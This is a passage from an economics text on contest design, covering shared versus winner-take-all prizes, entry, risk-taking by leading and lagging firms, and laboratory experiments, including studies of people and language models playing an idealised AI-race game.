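Depending on contestants' preferences, a larger shared reward can also reduce effort. Doubling the reward doubles the return on an extra unit of effort, but a contestant that already receives plenty may require more reward for that effort. Dickson and colleagues' condition implies that a contestant will try less hard when the reward grows if doubling the money it receives more than doubles the reward it requires for an extra unit of effort. For example, if that required reward quadruples and each unit of effort is equally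 burdensome, doubling the shared reward halves equilibrium effort. Dickson and colleagues apply the idea to lobbying for public funds, which may intensify when governments cut spending. A laboratory that needs revenue to survive might behave the same way, whereas a firm that simply maximises profit would not.

If firms are indifferent to risk, random noise in performance does not make predicted effort differ between the two rules. In Cason and colleagues' model, two contestants compete for a prize of 100, an effort of *e* costs *e*²/100, and a random factor multiplies each contestant's effort. The table gives equilibrium effort for two ranges of that factor.

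| Range of the random factor | Lottery | Sharing | Best performance wins everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 70.7 |
| 0 to 2 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 50.0 |

Extra effort changes a contestant's share most when the two performances are equal, and luck tends to make them unequal. More luck therefore lowers effort by the same amount under sharing and in the lottery. It lowers effort much more when the best performance wins everything, so effort in a winner-take-all race is closer to effort under sharing when luck plays a large part than when it plays little. Luck also makes the size of a share uncertain, so for risk-averse firms a share differs less from a lottery ticket.

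### What it costs to enter and to serve customers

Shared prizes and lotteries remain equivalent when every firm pays a fixed cost before competing, but the cost limits how many firms enter. At *d* = 1, each firm's profit before the entry cost is *V*/*N*². If *V* = 100, that is 25 with two firms, 11.1 with three and 6.3 with four, so an entry cost of 10 lets three firms enter profitably but keeps out a fourth.

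In an all-pay auction, by contrast, identical firms make no profit, so they cannot recover an entry cost. If they decide in turn and can see who has already entered, the second firm stays out and the first wins without any effort. Total effort is then zero, compared with 100 units when three firms are committed to competing. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007), in *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, also studied contestants who decide whether to enter before they choose their effort. The usual prediction is that adding potential entrants, or making their effort more productive, will use up more of the reward. They found that this is far from general and requires relatively weak contestants.

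The equivalence fails if firms pay a fixed cost only after they have won business. Suppose that any firm with customers must build a factory that costs 10. In the lottery only the winner builds one, so the firms compete for a net prize of 90 and each spends 20. Under sharing all three firms build factories. The cost doesn't depend on the size of a firm's share, so each still spends 22.2 on the competition. Expected profit per firm is 10 in the lottery and only 1.1 under sharing.

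Unequal ability can also affect entry. In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) found that more people entered under proportional sharing than in a winner-take-all tournament, because sharing discouraged weaker contestants less.

### Rewards that grow with effort

One firm's work may enlarge the reward for everyone, as when its research persuades customers that a new kind of product is worth buying. Suppose that each unit of effort by any firm adds *b* units to the total reward. A firm's profit is then

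(*V* + *bX*) × *x*/*X* − *x* = *V* × *x*/*X* − (1 − *b*) × *x*.

The firm's share of the added reward is exactly what its own effort added. The contest is therefore the same as before, except that a unit of effort now costs the firm 1 − *b* instead of 1. Equilibrium effort becomes

*e* = *V*(*N* − 1)/(*N*²(1 − *b*)).

At *b* = 0.25, each of the three firms spends 29.6 instead of 22.2. Total effort rises from 66.7 to 88.9 and the reward from 100 to 122.2. Both grow by 22.2, so competition uses up the whole increase in the reward and each firm's profit is still 11.1.

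The firms would make more money if they all spent less, because a unit of effort costs 1 and adds only 0.25 to the total. But none has a reason to cut back alone. Chung (1996), in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, found that total effort is excessive even when each contestant's effort enlarges the prize and so benefits its rivals. This excess, like the one in Loury's patent races, could disappear if the research is worth much more to society than to the firms.

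The formula works only if *b* is less than one, and predicted effort becomes implausibly large well before *b* reaches one. At *b* = 0.9, each firm would spend 222. In practice, the first improvements to a product are likely to enlarge its market more than later ones, so *b* would fall as effort rose.

A lottery for the whole enlarged reward would give the same result as sharing. But a winner-take-all race may discard the losers' work, so that the reward grows only with the winner's own effort. Each firm then spends 25.8 at *b* = 0.25, compared with 29.6 under sharing. A modeller therefore needs to know whose work enlarges the reward, because sharing can make firms try harder than a lottery would if the losers' work counts only under sharing.

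### Customers who spread out and customers who crowd

A market resembles proportional sharing when many customers choose separately and better quality attracts some of them but not all. Suppose 100 customers bring one unit of reward each, and each picks a supplier by a separate raffle in which a firm's chances match its share of total quality. A firm with a third of the quality would receive 33.3 units on average, the same as in a single raffle for the whole market. But the standard deviation of its reward, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, would be less than 5 units, compared with 47 in the single raffle. With a million customers, the firm's share would hardly vary.

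Customers spread out in this way partly because their tastes and needs differ. If they copy one another or must all adopt the same standard, their separate choices become more like a single raffle. Even when they choose independently, small differences in quality can produce very unequal shares.

In 1981 Sherwin Rosen, Lazear's co-author on tournaments, tried to explain why the best performers in such markets earn far more than the second rank when most customers can barely tell them apart, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*. His explanation combined two conditions. Customers regard lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent, and one performance can serve a large audience, as a singer's recording does. A surgeon can treat only so many patients, so the second-best surgeon still has work, but the best singer's recording can reach everyone. Perri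 (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, argued that Rosen's model does not need the first condition, because total earnings rise disproportionately with talent when more talented people sell more.

The formula for shares can represent such a market if quality replaces effort. Suppose the 11, 10 and 10 in the earlier example of decisiveness are levels of quality. With an exponent of 1, the second-place ratio is 0.91. With an exponent of 20, the leader's 77 per cent chance of winning becomes a 77 per cent share of the market, each rival takes 11.5 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.15.

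Firms may spend little even when shares are very unequal, because spending may do little to improve quality. If doubling a firm's spending raises its quality by only 7 per cent, quality rises roughly with spending to the power 0.1. The decisiveness of spending, *d*, is then a tenth of the exponent on quality. An exponent of 5 gives *d* = 0.5, and each of three identical firms spends 11.1. An exponent of 20 gives *d* = 2, which is above the limit for three firms, so on average they spend their entire expected reward. To predict effort in a real market, a forecaster therefore has to estimate both how much spending improves quality and how strongly customers respond to quality.

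## Predicting who will gamble

Firms choose what kind of research to do as well as how much to spend on it. A laboratory can refine a method that reliably brings small improvements, or try an unproven one that will probably fail but might put it well ahead. Two projects with the same average result can be worth very different amounts in a race, because the prize for finishing first goes to whoever is ahead, even if the lead is small.

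### A gamble for the firm behind

Suppose two firms have one round left and the laggard is two steps behind. The leader will advance one step for certain. The laggard can do the same, or it can gamble on a 20 per cent chance of advancing five steps and an 80 per cent chance of advancing none. Both options average one step, but the laggard is sure to finish second if it takes the ordinary step and has a 20 per cent chance of winning if it gambles.

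Under 100/0, the gamble is worth 20 to the laggard and the ordinary step is worth nothing. Under 60/40, the gamble is worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44 and the ordinary step is worth 40. The laggard gambles in both cases, although the second prize reduces what it gains by gambling from 20 to 4. Because it can't finish lower than second, it gains from gambling whenever the first prize is larger than the second.

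Suppose the gamble also carries an independent 10 per cent chance of losing everything, as when a rushed product injures customers and the firm has to close. Under a 100/0 split the laggard still gambles, because the gamble has an expected value of 18 and the ordinary step is worth 0. Under 60/40 it takes the ordinary step, which is worth 40, because the gamble puts the second prize at risk and is worth only 39.6.

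The second decision is close. If the gamble succeeds with probability *p* and leads to forfeiture with probability *f*, the laggard takes it when

(1 − *f*) × [*V*₂ + *p* × (*V*₁ − *V*₂)] > *V*₂.

With these chances, the laggard gambles if the second-place ratio is below 0.64. It would not gamble under a 60/40 split, where the ratio is just above that limit at 0.67, but it would under a 65/35 split, where the ratio is 0.54. The laggard would accept a forfeiture risk of up to 9 per cent under a 60/40 split, and any risk short of certainty under 100/0.

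With three firms, a second prize can prevent a gamble even when there is no risk of forfeiture. If a third firm starts half a step behind the laggard and also advances one step for certain, a failed gamble drops the laggard to third. Under 100/0/0 the laggard gambles, because the gamble is worth 20 and the ordinary step earns nothing. Under 60/40/0 it takes the ordinary step, which secures 40, because the gamble is worth only 12.

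If the firms share the reward in proportion to performance, the laggard's choice depends on decisiveness. Suppose that before the last round the leader has completed ten steps and the laggard eight. Each firm's share depends on its total steps raised to the power *d*. With no risk of forfeiture, the laggard expects the following shares of 100.

| Decisiveness *d* | Ordinary step | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
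| 1 | 45.0 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 26.8 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 19.5 |

At *d* = 1 the laggard slightly prefers the ordinary step, because the first extra steps add more to its share than later ones. At *d* = 20 the market is close to winner-take-all, and the gamble is worth about as much as it would be in a winner-take-all market. A 10 per cent risk of forfeiture would deter the laggard from gambling at *d* = 5 but not at *d* = 20.

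### When leaders play safe

So far the leader has had no choice. If it can take the same gamble, with a separate chance of success, it does slightly better by gambling too. If it plays safe, it wins whenever the laggard's gamble fails, which is 80 per cent of the time. If it gambles, its two-step lead means it loses only when its own gamble fails and the laggard's succeeds, so it wins 84 per cent of the time.

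A risk of disqualification changes this. If each gamble has a 10 per cent chance of disqualifying the firm that takes it, and the surviving firm then wins, the leader under 100/0 has an 82 per cent chance of winning if it plays safe and a 77 per cent chance if it gambles. Working out both firms' best choices together gives these predictions.

| Risk of forfeiture | 100/0 | 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both gamble | Both gamble |
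| 10 per cent | Only the laggard gambles | Neither gambles |

The leader also has to consider whether the two gambles would succeed or fail together. If both firms bet on the same scientific idea, the leader can copy the laggard's gamble and stay two steps ahead whatever happens. The leading yacht in a two-boat race does this when it turns each time its rival turns, so that both sail in the same wind. A laggard therefore needs an approach that is both risky and different from the leader's.

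In longer races, the leader is often cautious and the laggard reckless. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives sufficient conditions for this pattern in a race with no fixed end, formalising the idea from sport that a losing team has nothing to lose. In *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007), two players influence how much their relative position varies but not its average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. The paper also gives a condition under which both players take risks.

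In the earlier working paper *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson assume that a player's earnings at each moment rise with its lead but stay within fixed limits. A player near the upper limit gains little by moving further ahead, and one near the lower limit loses little by falling further back. A second prize raises the lower limit but doesn't remove it, so a trailing player that has already secured second place may still gamble.

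*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* recommends taking as much risk as possible from a weak position and as little as possible from a strong one, but finds that an intermediate amount is sometimes best.

Laggards may also gamble because ordinary progress has become too expensive for them. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models two firms that each choose between a standard technology and a "crazy" one with a lower chance of success. The standard technology costs the follower more as it falls further behind, but the cost of the crazy one stays the same, so the follower switches once the gap is large enough. A forecaster who sees a trailing laboratory abandon the leader's methods therefore can't conclude from this alone that second place pays badly.

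### Gambling before giving up

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models a winner-take-all race between two firms in which the laggard can quit as well as gamble. The title refers to the long, desperate throw a losing American football team tries when time is short. Each firm pays a running cost to stay in the race, and can either progress at a steady rate or choose a risky method whose results vary around an average. At every moment, the firm in front has some chance of making the final discovery, which ends the race.

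The follower always gambles before it gives up, even if the risky method is slower on average. If both firms used the steady method, the gap between them would never change, and the follower would be paying to stay in a race it could not win. A worse risky method makes the follower quit sooner, but doesn't stop it from gambling first.

For example, suppose the prize is 100, staying in costs 10 a year, the leader has a 20 per cent chance of making the discovery each year, and firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Suppose also that the steady method brings one step a year, while the risky method averages one step a year but typically strays from that average by one step. Liu's equations then imply that the follower quits when it is 1.18 steps behind. If the prize doubles to 200, the follower stays in until it is 2.03 steps behind, so a larger winner-take-all prize prolongs the gambling.

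The leader's choice depends on how good the risky method is.

| Average progress with the risky method | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| One step a year or less | Gambles until it quits | Plays safe |
| Between 1 and 1.17 steps | Gambles until it quits | Gambles only when the follower is close to quitting |
| 1.17 steps or more | Gambles until it quits | Always gambles |

In the middle row, the leader gambles to make its rival quit, which would guarantee the leader the prize. When the leader is far ahead, even a bad result is unlikely to let the follower catch up, so the leader takes more risk with a large lead than with a small one, the opposite of what the football analogy suggests.

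The leader in Liu's model never takes a gamble that only matches the steady method on average, but the leader in the one-round example does. The gamble in that example was lopsided, since it could yield four steps more than the ordinary step or one step fewer. In Liu's model, good and bad surprises are equally likely and each extra step of lead is worth less than the one before, so a leader has more to lose than to gain from variation alone.

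Liu then gives the follower some chance of making the discovery too, and asks how to divide a fixed budget so that the discovery comes as early as possible. A single prize is best if the budget is small relative to the cost of competing; otherwise, the split should be almost even. For example, if the budget is 100 and the yearly chance of discovery is 20 per cent for the leader and 10 per cent for the follower, a single prize is best only when the running cost is above 15 a year.

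If staying in the race costs 18 a year, the leader stays in for a single prize because it expects to receive 20 a year. With a 60/40 split, the leader would expect only 16, and both firms would quit immediately. If staying in costs 12, the follower expects 10 a year from a single prize and quits when it falls far enough behind. With a 60/40 split, it expects 14 and stays in however large the gap. The discovery then takes 3.3 years on average with both firms working, compared with five years for the leader alone.

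In this model, a second prize keeps the follower in the race, and the follower keeps gambling because no firm forfeits anything when a gamble fails. Whether shared prizes reduce recklessness therefore depends on what a firm would lose if its gamble failed. If it would lose only ground in the race, a second prize may increase the total amount of gambling.

### When the firms are level

Firms may gamble even when neither is behind. Suppose two level firms can each take either one certain step or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of one and a half steps and a 40 per cent chance of none. The gamble averages only 0.9 steps, but it beats a cautious rival 60 per cent of the time, leaving the cautious firm a 40 per cent chance of winning. Both firms therefore gamble, so each still has an even chance, but the technology advances more slowly on average. Seel and Strack (2013) studied this general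 kind of gambling in contests with a single prize.

When contestants choose both their risk and their effort, as in Hvide's (2002) work on tournaments, they can also take more risk in place of working harder. In Lazear and Rosen's model, doubling the spread of luck halves the incentive to try. If the burden of effort rises with its square, two equal workers who both choose a method with twice the spread put in half the effort and bear a quarter of the burden, and each still wins half the time. An employer who widens the gap between the prizes to get more effort may lose some of the benefit if the workers can also choose how much risk to take.

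Economists have asked since at least Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) whether competition makes research riskier than society would want. *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (Cabral, 1994) found that the market takes too little risk in a simple contest model of product innovation, which agrees with conventional wisdom but contradicts much of the earlier theory. A gamble that fails harmlessly and occasionally produces a breakthrough may be worth more to the public than to the firm. This argument for taking more risk doesn't apply to gambles whose failures harm people outside the firm.

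### People in an AI-race game

Experiments on tournaments broadly agree with the theory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, review these experiments, including those by Nieken and Sliwka (2010) and Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014). They conclude that people often take more risk when it improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win, or when the contest is closer to winner-take-all. The effect also varies with the rules, gender and whether a person won or lost earlier contests.

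Their own experiment put pairs of online participants in charge of rival technology companies. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed it. In each round, both participants chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward. The player who had moved further then received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize equally.

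Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. The first was that people would play Safe more often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. The second was that people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, would predict their Unsafe choices.

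The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onward, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. Their choices among the gambles did not predict how they raced.

The researchers later added a version with a maximum of 10 per cent, in which people chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time. That difference was statistically significant in simple comparisons, but it disappeared once the analysis accounted for the players' earlier moves and backgrounds. The mix of nationalities also differed, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of participants in the added version, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent version.

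The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 9 units from the rounds and 50 from the tied prize, for a total of 59. A player who chose Unsafe just once against such a rival would win outright. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that player would face only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and could expect 99.4 units. If the winner had received 60 and the loser 40, the player could have expected 63.4 units, only slightly more than the 59 from always choosing Safe. But Fernández Domingos and Han never varied the prizes, so their experiment can't show whether a second prize makes people more careful.

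The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis done after the registered predictions failed. The clearest pattern was imitation. In a model that treats each influence separately, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the fullest model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. That estimate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds rose with the lead instead. In simpler models with a single effect for position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant at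 the 5 per cent level.

Two features of the game make it hard to tell how a player's position affects their choices. Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so people who like to play Unsafe tend to be in the lead. Also, only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Someone sure to lose could therefore choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more in every round, whereas a laggard in the earlier gambling example risked its second prize. Players who are behind may choose Unsafe more often because they fear losing, because it safely earns them a little more, or both.

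### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play against copies of themselves under the same rules and for the same prize. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices for five of the models at each maximum risk, with 20 players per cell. It includes human results for comparison, which leave out the first round. The last row gives the predictions of a model of evolving strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han built for the game.

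| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |

The three Gemini models took fewer risks as the penalty grew, while the two OpenAI models showed no consistent response. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its choices were closer to the evolutionary prediction than people's were. That prediction assumes strategies with higher payoffs spread quickly, and Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human results only by adding a lot of random behaviour.

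GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but similar averages can come from different ways of playing. People's choices depended mostly on the rival's last move, while no single factor strongly predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Pham and colleagues could not match half of its games to any common pattern of play.

Position had no consistent effect either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 19.7 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33.1 per cent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a strong risk-taker, leaders chose Unsafe more often than those in last place, at 63.2 per cent against 50.2 per cent. As in the human game, Unsafe choices help players take the lead, so neither comparison isolates the effect of being ahead.

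The description of the executive affected play far more than position did. Across the seven models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played, so the effect of a prompt is a poor guide to the effect of temperament.

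It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly in only one, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22.2 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 16.7 per cent. A model that can't calculate the value of a gamble may still choose Unsafe, but its choice is weak evidence of how firms would respond to the same prizes.

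## Checking the predictions on effort and entry against experiments

Experiments have mostly confirmed the theory's predictions about which prize structures draw more effort, but not its predictions about how much effort people make. People usually spend more than the equilibrium amount in lottery contests and in contests where the prize is shared. The excess varies with the prize structure, so it also changes how the structures compare.

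Economists run two kinds of experiment on effort. In one, participants receive money and choose how much to spend on improving their chances of winning a prize. The experimenter sets the costs and the role of luck, so they can calculate the equilibrium and compare it with what people do. In the other, participants do real work, such as arithmetic or selling. Nobody knows exactly how skilled they are or how tiresome they find the work, so the theory can usually predict only which prize structure will lead them to produce more.

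### Three rules for awarding the same prize

In their 2020 experiment, Cason and colleagues had 144 undergraduates at Purdue University test their model's three prize rules: a lottery, a shared prize and a contest won by the best performance. The students competed in pairs, with a new random opponent every round, and chose an effort between 0 and 100. Everyone played 20 rounds under each rule. Half the sessions used the narrower range of luck and half the wider one.

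| Rule | Random factor | Predicted effort | Average effort | Predicted profit | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance wins everything | 0.5 to 1.5 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| | 0 to 2 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Lottery | 0.5 to 1.5 | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| | 0 to 2 | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Sharing | 0.5 to 1.5 | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| | 0 to 2 | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

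As predicted, students tried hardest when the best performance won everything. More luck lowered average effort under all three rules, although the drop under sharing was only marginally significant. The sizes of the differences were far from those predicted, however. With the narrower range of luck, the best-performance rule was predicted to draw about twice as much effort as the lottery, but it drew only 22 per cent more.

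In theory, the lottery and sharing should have drawn equal effort and left students with equal profits. In practice, the lottery drew about 13 per cent more effort with the narrower range of luck and 9 per cent more with the wider one. Because costs rose with the square of effort, the excess was larger in money. With the narrower range, the average student spent 30 units in the lottery and 23 under sharing, compared with an equilibrium of 12. Students therefore kept more of the prize money when they shared it.

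The predicted efforts range from 31 to 71, while the observed averages lie between 42 and 62. Cason and colleagues suggest that participants may have been drawn towards the middle of the permitted range. Someone who picked numbers near 50 because they had no idea what to do would appear to put in more effort than predicted in the lottery, and less when the best performance won. The close match in the table's second row is therefore weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the equilibrium there is 50.

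### One prize or two in a lottery contest

Sheremeta (2009) tested Clark and Riis's double raffle directly in an experiment reported in *Essays on Experimental Investigation of Lottery Contests* and separately as *Contest Design*. Purdue undergraduates competed in groups of four for prizes totaling 120 units, and each had 60 units to spend per round. In the main comparison, 48 of them played 30 rounds for a single prize of 120 and 30 rounds for prizes of 90 and 30. Another 48 played for two prizes of 60, and also in separate pairs, with one prize of 60 for each pair.

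| Prizes | Predicted effort per person | Average effort | Excess | Share of the reward spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 33% | 100% |
| 90 and 30 | 20.0 | 29.3 | 47% | 98% |
| 60 and 60 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 23% | 72% |
| 60 in each of two pairs | 15.0 | 19.7 | 31% | 66% |

The four averages are in the predicted order. But moving a quarter of the reward to second place hardly changed effort, and the difference became statistically significant only in the last 15 rounds. Splitting the reward equally cut effort from 30.0 to 21.6, a larger drop than the theory predicted.

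Dislike of risk may account for part of this pattern. Sheremeta also had the students choose between a guaranteed dollar and a series of gambles. The median student's choices are consistent with valuing money in proportion to its amount raised to the power 0.73. If everyone valued the prizes that way and effort remained an ordinary cost, Clark and Riis's formula would predict almost the same effort for prizes of 90 and 30 as for a single prize of 120, and about 6 per cent less for two prizes of 60. This rough calculation leaves most of the 28 per cent drop under equal prizes unexplained. Different students played for the equal prizes and the single prize, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the two groups.

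### Why people overspend

An average of 30 is half of the 60 units that Sheremeta's students had, and is what they would have spent on average by picking numbers at random. He fitted a model of noisy choice, in which people choose profitable options more often than unprofitable ones but make mistakes. For the single prize and for the 90/30 split, he could not rule out that the choices were random.

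If mistakes are the cause, a smaller budget should reduce the overspending, because it limits how far people can overshoot. Sheremeta therefore gave 12 new students 40 units a round instead of 60. Average effort for the single prize fell to 21.6, slightly below the equilibrium of 22.5, and for the 90/30 split it fell to 21. In another experiment, he gave students 120 units and the average was 34.1. The equilibrium is the same in all these versions, because even 40 units are more than enough to pay for it. One session with 12 people is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the apparent competitiveness in laboratory contests depends on how much money the experimenter hands out.

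Some people also like to win. Cason and colleagues asked their students to compete once more for a prize of zero, and almost 60 per cent spent something on it. The 15 who tried hardest in that contest made about 9 units more effort than the others under each of the three rules. Across the whole sample, this wish to win was about twice as strongly related to effort in the lottery as under sharing, so it may help explain why the lottery drew more effort. Risk aversion reduced effort, most of all in the lottery. Eisenkopf and Teyssier found the same ranking of lottery and sharing in a different setting and, according to Cason and colleagues, attribute it to a dislike of unequal outcomes.

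Overspending varies with how prizes are awarded, so a forecaster cannot correct for it by raising every prediction by the same percentage. In Sheremeta's experiment, the excess was twice as large for the 90/30 split as for two equal prizes. This overspending nearly closed the predicted gap in spending between one prize and two unequal ones, and widened the gap between one prize and two equal ones. In the experiment on three rules, spending differed between the lottery and sharing, although the theory predicts no difference.

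Practice helps a little. Sheremeta's students spent less in later rounds than in earlier ones, but after 30 rounds their choices were still scattered over the whole range from 0 to 60.

### When several winners did better than one

Paying several places can also raise effort. Lim, Ahearne and Ham (2009), in *Designing Sales Contests*, began with a model in which salespeople dislike risk and luck raises or lowers each person's sales, roughly along a bell curve. They first measured how much their participants, students of sales management, disliked risk, and found that the value of money to them rose approximately with the square root of the amount. They then calculated the best prizes for groups of eight sharing $15 a round, and had 24 students play 15 rounds under each prize schedule.

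| Prizes | Predicted effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 62.8 | 58.1 |
| $5, $5 and $5 | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| $8.75, $4.46, $1.61 and $0.18 | 82.2 | 75.4 |

Three equal prizes drew 28 per cent more effort than a single prize. Ranking the prizes added nothing measurable, although the theory predicted a small gain. A second experiment, in which 48 students played under both equal and ranked prizes, gave the same result. Average effort was 76.3 under each, against predictions of 76.5 for equal prizes and 81.6 for ranked ones.

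Participants in this experiment did not overspend on average. Lim and colleagues kept words such as "contest" and "winning" out of the instructions, which may have weakened participants' desire to win for its own sake.

Lim and colleagues' result seems to contradict Sheremeta's, but second prizes produce more effort, relative to first prizes, in their contest than in Sheremeta's. If nobody minds risk, a unit of second prize produces five-ninths as much effort as a unit of first prize in Sheremeta's four-person raffle, and five-sevenths as much with eight people and the kind of luck in Lim and colleagues' contest. A milder aversion to risk is therefore enough to make a second prize worthwhile in their contest, though some aversion is still necessary. By their formula, people indifferent to risk would try 40 per cent harder for one prize of $15 than for three of $5.

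Lim and colleagues then tested the question with 60 trained salespeople in their twenties who raised funds for an American public university. The salespeople were divided at random into groups of 15 and sold sponsorships for a golf tournament for six weeks. Two groups competed for a single prize of $300, and the other two for five prizes of $60. Sales averaged $897 per person with one prize and $1,391 with five, which is 55 per cent more. In a second contest, for donations, five equal prizes of $40 brought in $358 per person and six ranked prizes with the same total brought in $333, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

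The estimated gain from having five winners is large but imprecise. Each group had 30 people and sales varied a lot from person to person, so the plausible range for the difference runs from $72 to $1,048. Lim and colleagues could observe sales but not effort, and a single sign sponsorship was worth $1,000, so a few lucky calls could shift a group's average.

Cason and colleagues (2010) report that in a maze-solving contest run by Freeman and Gelber (2010), people also solved more mazes in total when several places paid than when only first place did.

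### Who enters and who gives up

Most of these experiments required people to compete, but the 2010 study let them decline. In its main part, 69 Purdue students added sets of two-digit numbers in six five-minute periods. Before each period, students chose between a piece rate of 40 cents per correct answer and a contest for $20 against three others. In half the periods the best score won the whole $20, and in the other half the four shared it in proportion to their scores. The opponents were drawn from 24 earlier students whose performance had been recorded, and each student saw how their three opponents had done at the piece rate before choosing.

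| Opponents | Entered when the winner took everything | Entered when the prize was shared |
|---|---|---|
| A group with one outstanding performer | 7% | 51% |
| A stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| A weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| All | 41% | 62% |

If the highest effort always wins and contestants have known, unequal abilities, the theory predicts that only the two strongest will try at all. The students' behavior roughly fit this prediction. When the winner took everything, they looked at the best rival's score and stayed out if it was high. When the prize was shared, they paid more attention to their rivals' average score.

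Contestants solved 1,509 problems under sharing, 40 per cent more than the 1,077 they solved under winner-take-all. The entire difference came from more students entering. Those who entered the winner-take-all contests solved slightly more problems each, because weaker students had stayed out. Students who declined to enter still solved problems at the piece rate. Including their answers, the totals were 2,580 under sharing and 2,517 under winner-take-all, so sharing drew work into the contest but created little extra work.

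The arithmetic task is better at measuring entry than effort. The 24 earlier students had no choice about entering, and they averaged 13.4 correct answers when the winner took everything and 13.6 under sharing. Someone doing sums in a laboratory for five minutes has little reason to hold back under either rule. Because the opponents were recorded, one student's decision to enter also could not affect anyone else's, whereas in a real race each firm's entry makes the race less attractive to the others.

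People entered too often. In 36 per cent of entries, a student with an accurate forecast would have expected to earn more from the piece rate, while in only 8.5 per cent of decisions to stay out would such a student have expected to earn more by entering. *Contests with entry fees* also finds excess entry when the fee is high. Those who entered bid more than the equilibrium amount at every fee, in groups of both two and three. An entry cost that in theory leaves room for exactly three firms may therefore fail to keep out a fourth.

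Even among people already in a contest, total effort can match a theory's prediction when individual effort doesn't. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, tested Moldovanu and Sela's model of how to divide prizes among people of different ability, which predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability. Total effort in the laboratory was consistent with the model, but people of low ability made little or no effort, and those of high ability made more than predicted. These errors offset each other in the total, but they would still distort a forecast of how many firms will remain active or of when the first firm will finish, which depends mainly on the strongest entrants.

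Falling behind during a contest has a similar effect when everything depends on one prize. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) compared repeated small prizes with one large prize that took past performance into account. The large prize drew more effort, as the paper's model predicted, but the difference was smaller than expected. With repeated prizes, first-round losers tried harder afterwards than winners who had made the same first-round effort, which the paper calls a revenge effect. With the single large prize, being behind intimidated contestants instead.

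### Prizes and contestants outside the laboratory

Ordinary field data make it hard to tell whether larger prizes increase effort, because the contests with the best prizes also tend to attract the best contestants. Sheremeta describes two studies of running races, both published in 2000. Maloney and McCormick found that runners performed better when the prizes were larger. Lynch and Zax also found better performance in American road races with a wider spread between the prizes, but the effect disappeared when they controlled for the runners' ability. They concluded that a wide spread attracts faster runners but doesn't make individual runners faster.

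If the same holds for firms, an industry in which first place pays far more than second may advance quickly because the most capable teams choose it, not because the gap makes each team work harder. Narrowing the gap would then slow that industry because some of those teams would go elsewhere.

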